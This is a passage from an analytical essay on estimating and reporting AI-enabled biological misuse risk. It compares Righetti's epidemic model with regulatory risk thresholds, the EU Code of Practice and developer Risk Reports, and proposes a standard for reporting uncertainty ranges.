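Regulators in other industries often set a risk threshold, a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, before anyone estimates the risk of a particular activity. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death from an activity to one in a million a year. For eight billion people, that would be 8,000 deaths a year. Righetti's median of 14,000 is above this limit, and the median of 7,000 from the experts who reviewed his model is just below it. His range implies a nearly two-thirds chance that the true figure is above the limit.

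The answer is clearer under limits on single events that kill many people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK's Health and Safety Commission treats a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. In scenario A, the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people is between 0.15% and 12.75%. Even the low end is 15 times the limit, so narrowing the range would not change the conclusion.

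These limits were not written for AI, however, and regulators disagree about them. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. That is five orders of magnitude, about twice as many as in the range for scenario A, so the choice of limit can matter more than the uncertainty in the estimate.

Many industries set two limits on risk. An activity above the upper limit cannot go ahead. Between the limits, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". The targeted safeguard would probably be justified under this standard anywhere in the range. It costs $20 billion and prevents $98 billion of harm at the median and $8.4 billion at the low end, so at worst it costs 2.4 times as much as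 the harm it prevents. A regulator could reasonably require it without deciding which part of the range is right.

### Limits that apply to AI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. By the definition Righetti quotes, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He concludes that scenario A meets this definition.

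The definition can be read in several ways. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 expected deaths a year, there is about a 90% chance that scenario A qualifies, but Righetti's median without AI also reaches 2,000. If the harm has to be worth at least $200 billion a year, the chance is about 40%. If the definition refers to a single event, every epidemic in the model qualifies, because each kills more than 10,000 people. Better estimates could not then settle whether a 1% yearly chance of such an event is too high, because the definition as Righetti quotes it contains no probability.

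The UK's National Risk Register plots risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact categories. Righetti plots his results on a similar matrix and finds that scenario A moves the risk into a more concerning category. If the likelihood bands had boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25% a year, Righetti's median of 1.05% would be just inside the 1% to 5% band, and the experts' median of 0.6% would be in the band below. His 90% interval would cover parts of four bands, which a bar on the matrix would show and a single dot would not.

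Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. Companies would first set a limit on risk, then use a risk model to find the level of AI capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. After that, they would rely mainly on this capability threshold, because evaluators can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks.

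The uncertainty remains, though. Suppose the limit is a 0.5% yearly chance of an epidemic, and a company wants to know what share of STEM graduates would have to succeed in the laboratory to reach it. With Righetti's central values for everything else, the share is about 12%. If the graduates' attempt rate is at the top of its range, the share falls to 1.2%, barely above the 1% who he thinks could succeed today. If the rate is at the bottom, the risk stays below the limit even if every graduate succeeds. So although the company can test accurately whether graduates have reached 12%, it cannot be confident that 12% is the right threshold.

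The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also relies mainly on capabilities. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and to release a model only if its risks are acceptable. They must also include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that tests missed some of the model's abilities or that users will get around its safeguards.

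The margin has to be "appropriate", which allows very different margins. Suppose a company's limit is 10,000 expected deaths a year. If it doubles its median estimate to be safe, it can release a model with a median of up to 5,000. If it instead requires the 95th percentile to be under the limit, and its range has the same shape as scenario A's, the median must be below about 460.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk under the Code. It sees an advantage in making them choose in advance, because they then cannot change the level just before a release. But a company that has not also committed to a statistic could still cut its estimate to a quarter of its value by switching from the mean to the median.

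### What developers publish

Under the Code, companies may express their estimates as numbers or words. Its examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines an unlikely event with a high impact.

At the end of 2025, Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts to estimate AI risk, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly measured capabilities rather than harm or likelihood.

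Developers have since started to publish broader assessments. Anthropic released its first Risk Report in February 2026, under a new version of its safety policy. The report evaluates how much catastrophic risk the company's AI systems pose in several categories, given their capabilities and the protections in place. Such an assessment is closer to an estimate of harm than a benchmark score is, but a company can describe a degree of risk without giving a probability or range.

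Outside reviewers have begun to check these judgements. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the report on risks from AI systems that automate research and development, then updated its review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make. It published both versions with a list of the differences, so readers can see how its assessment changed. The same practice would be useful for estimates of misuse risk, where a small change in one input can double the result.

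Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. The Trust also approves the company's choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

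Some developers are also turning to safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk model results as evidence in these cases. A wide range can support some claims much better than others. Based on Righetti's range for scenario A, a developer could claim with about 87% confidence that expected deaths are below 100,000 a year, but with only about 42% confidence that they are below 10,000. A developer who only calls the risk "low" does not tell the reader which of these claims it is making.

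### A standard for reporting the range

A useful report of a misuse estimate includes at least six things:

1. What the range is over. It should say whether the range describes an average over many years or the outcome of a single year, and which attackers and period it covers. A 1.05% yearly chance is about 10% over a decade.
2. The median and the mean, and which of them the decision relied on.
3. The parameters that account for most of the width. In the epidemic model, these are the attempt rate and the number of deaths.
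4. The assumptions and routes to harm that the model leaves out, and whether including them would probably raise or lower the estimate.
5. How much the experts disagreed. Their individual answers are best, because a group median can hide the disagreement.
6. What evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. For example, if a trial found that AI raised graduates' laboratory success rate to 3% instead of 11%, the hand calculation for scenario A would fall from about 1.1% a year to 0.6%.

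The Code already requires some of this. Companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use a model, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing it would no longer hold.

The report should also state the harm that AI adds separately from the total, as an absolute number. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The report should define its baseline too, because if five companies offer equally capable systems, each can say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, even if together they raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

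Here is a bad summary of scenario A:

> AI systems that pass these tests would kill 14,000 people a year. This is a significant risk, although the estimate is highly uncertain.

It presents an average as a yearly death toll, attributes the baseline deaths to AI and gives no range. A better summary is longer:

> If AI systems pass both tests and nobody adds new safeguards, the chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic would be about 1% a year (90% interval 0.15% to 13%), compared with 0.15% without AI help. Most years would have no deaths, but an epidemic could kill millions. Averaged over all years, the median estimate is 14,000 deaths a year (1,200 to 305,000), about 12,000 more than without AI, and the mean is roughly 58,000. Most of the uncertainty is about how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die in an epidemic, neither of which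 laboratory tests measure. The estimate excludes states, larger groups and diseases that do not spread between people, so the total biological risk is probably higher. The median of six outside experts was 7,000 deaths a year, with a wider range (500 to 550,000), and their individual answers varied even more. Better intelligence on how often people plan such attacks would narrow the range.

Someone who reads only the first two sentences still learns what the estimate is conditional on, how likely the event is and what AI changes.

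### False precision

Even a careful summary gives figures that look like measurements, although several inputs are guesses. Critics worry that readers will trust the figures too much. One response is Aven and Renn's recommendation to keep terrorism risk analysis semi-quantitative. Analysts can also use broad bands, as the risk matrices do, though a tiny difference may then move a result near a boundary into another category.

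Describing risk only in words also has drawbacks. The Code's example of a matrix entry lists the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". That description fits both Righetti's baseline and scenario A, so it would not show a sevenfold increase in risk. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove than a prediction that it will rise tenfold. Two experts may also agree that a risk is low without noticing that one means 0.01% a year and the other means 1%.

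Even when people describe a risk in words and have no number to hide, their decision implies something about its size. In the earlier example, a company that refuses to pay $20 billion for a safeguard that prevents 80% of the harm is acting as if the harm were below $25 billion a year, or about 2,900 deaths. Writing that number down lets others ask whether the company believes it.

The more serious worry is that a company will use the numbers to justify a release it has already decided on. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". This would be easy with the epidemic model. Halving everyone's attempt rate, halving the death toll and lowering the chance of escalation from 20% to 15% would cut the median for scenario A from 14,000 deaths a year to about 2,600. All three changes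 are well within Righetti's published ranges, so a reviewer would struggle to show that any of them was wrong.

A company that describes risk in words instead of numbers has even more freedom, since it does not have to defend any inputs. But it cannot cite 100,000 simulated draws, which could make a bad estimate more persuasive by making it look rigorous. That danger is a good reason not to let a single number decide a release, but a weaker reason not to publish numbers, because critics can find the three changed inputs only if the company has published them. Righetti put his model online so that readers can enter their own values and see how the results change.

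Koessler and colleagues suggest other protections, such as having companies bring in outside assessors and having regulators make their own estimates. Regulators are well placed to estimate the attempt rate because governments hold intelligence on malicious actors that companies lack. Companies could also ask a different person to estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can adjust an answer to reach a desired total. However, an assessor who sees only one step cannot judge how it depends on the others. Someone would still have to add those correlations to the model, and that person could influence the total.
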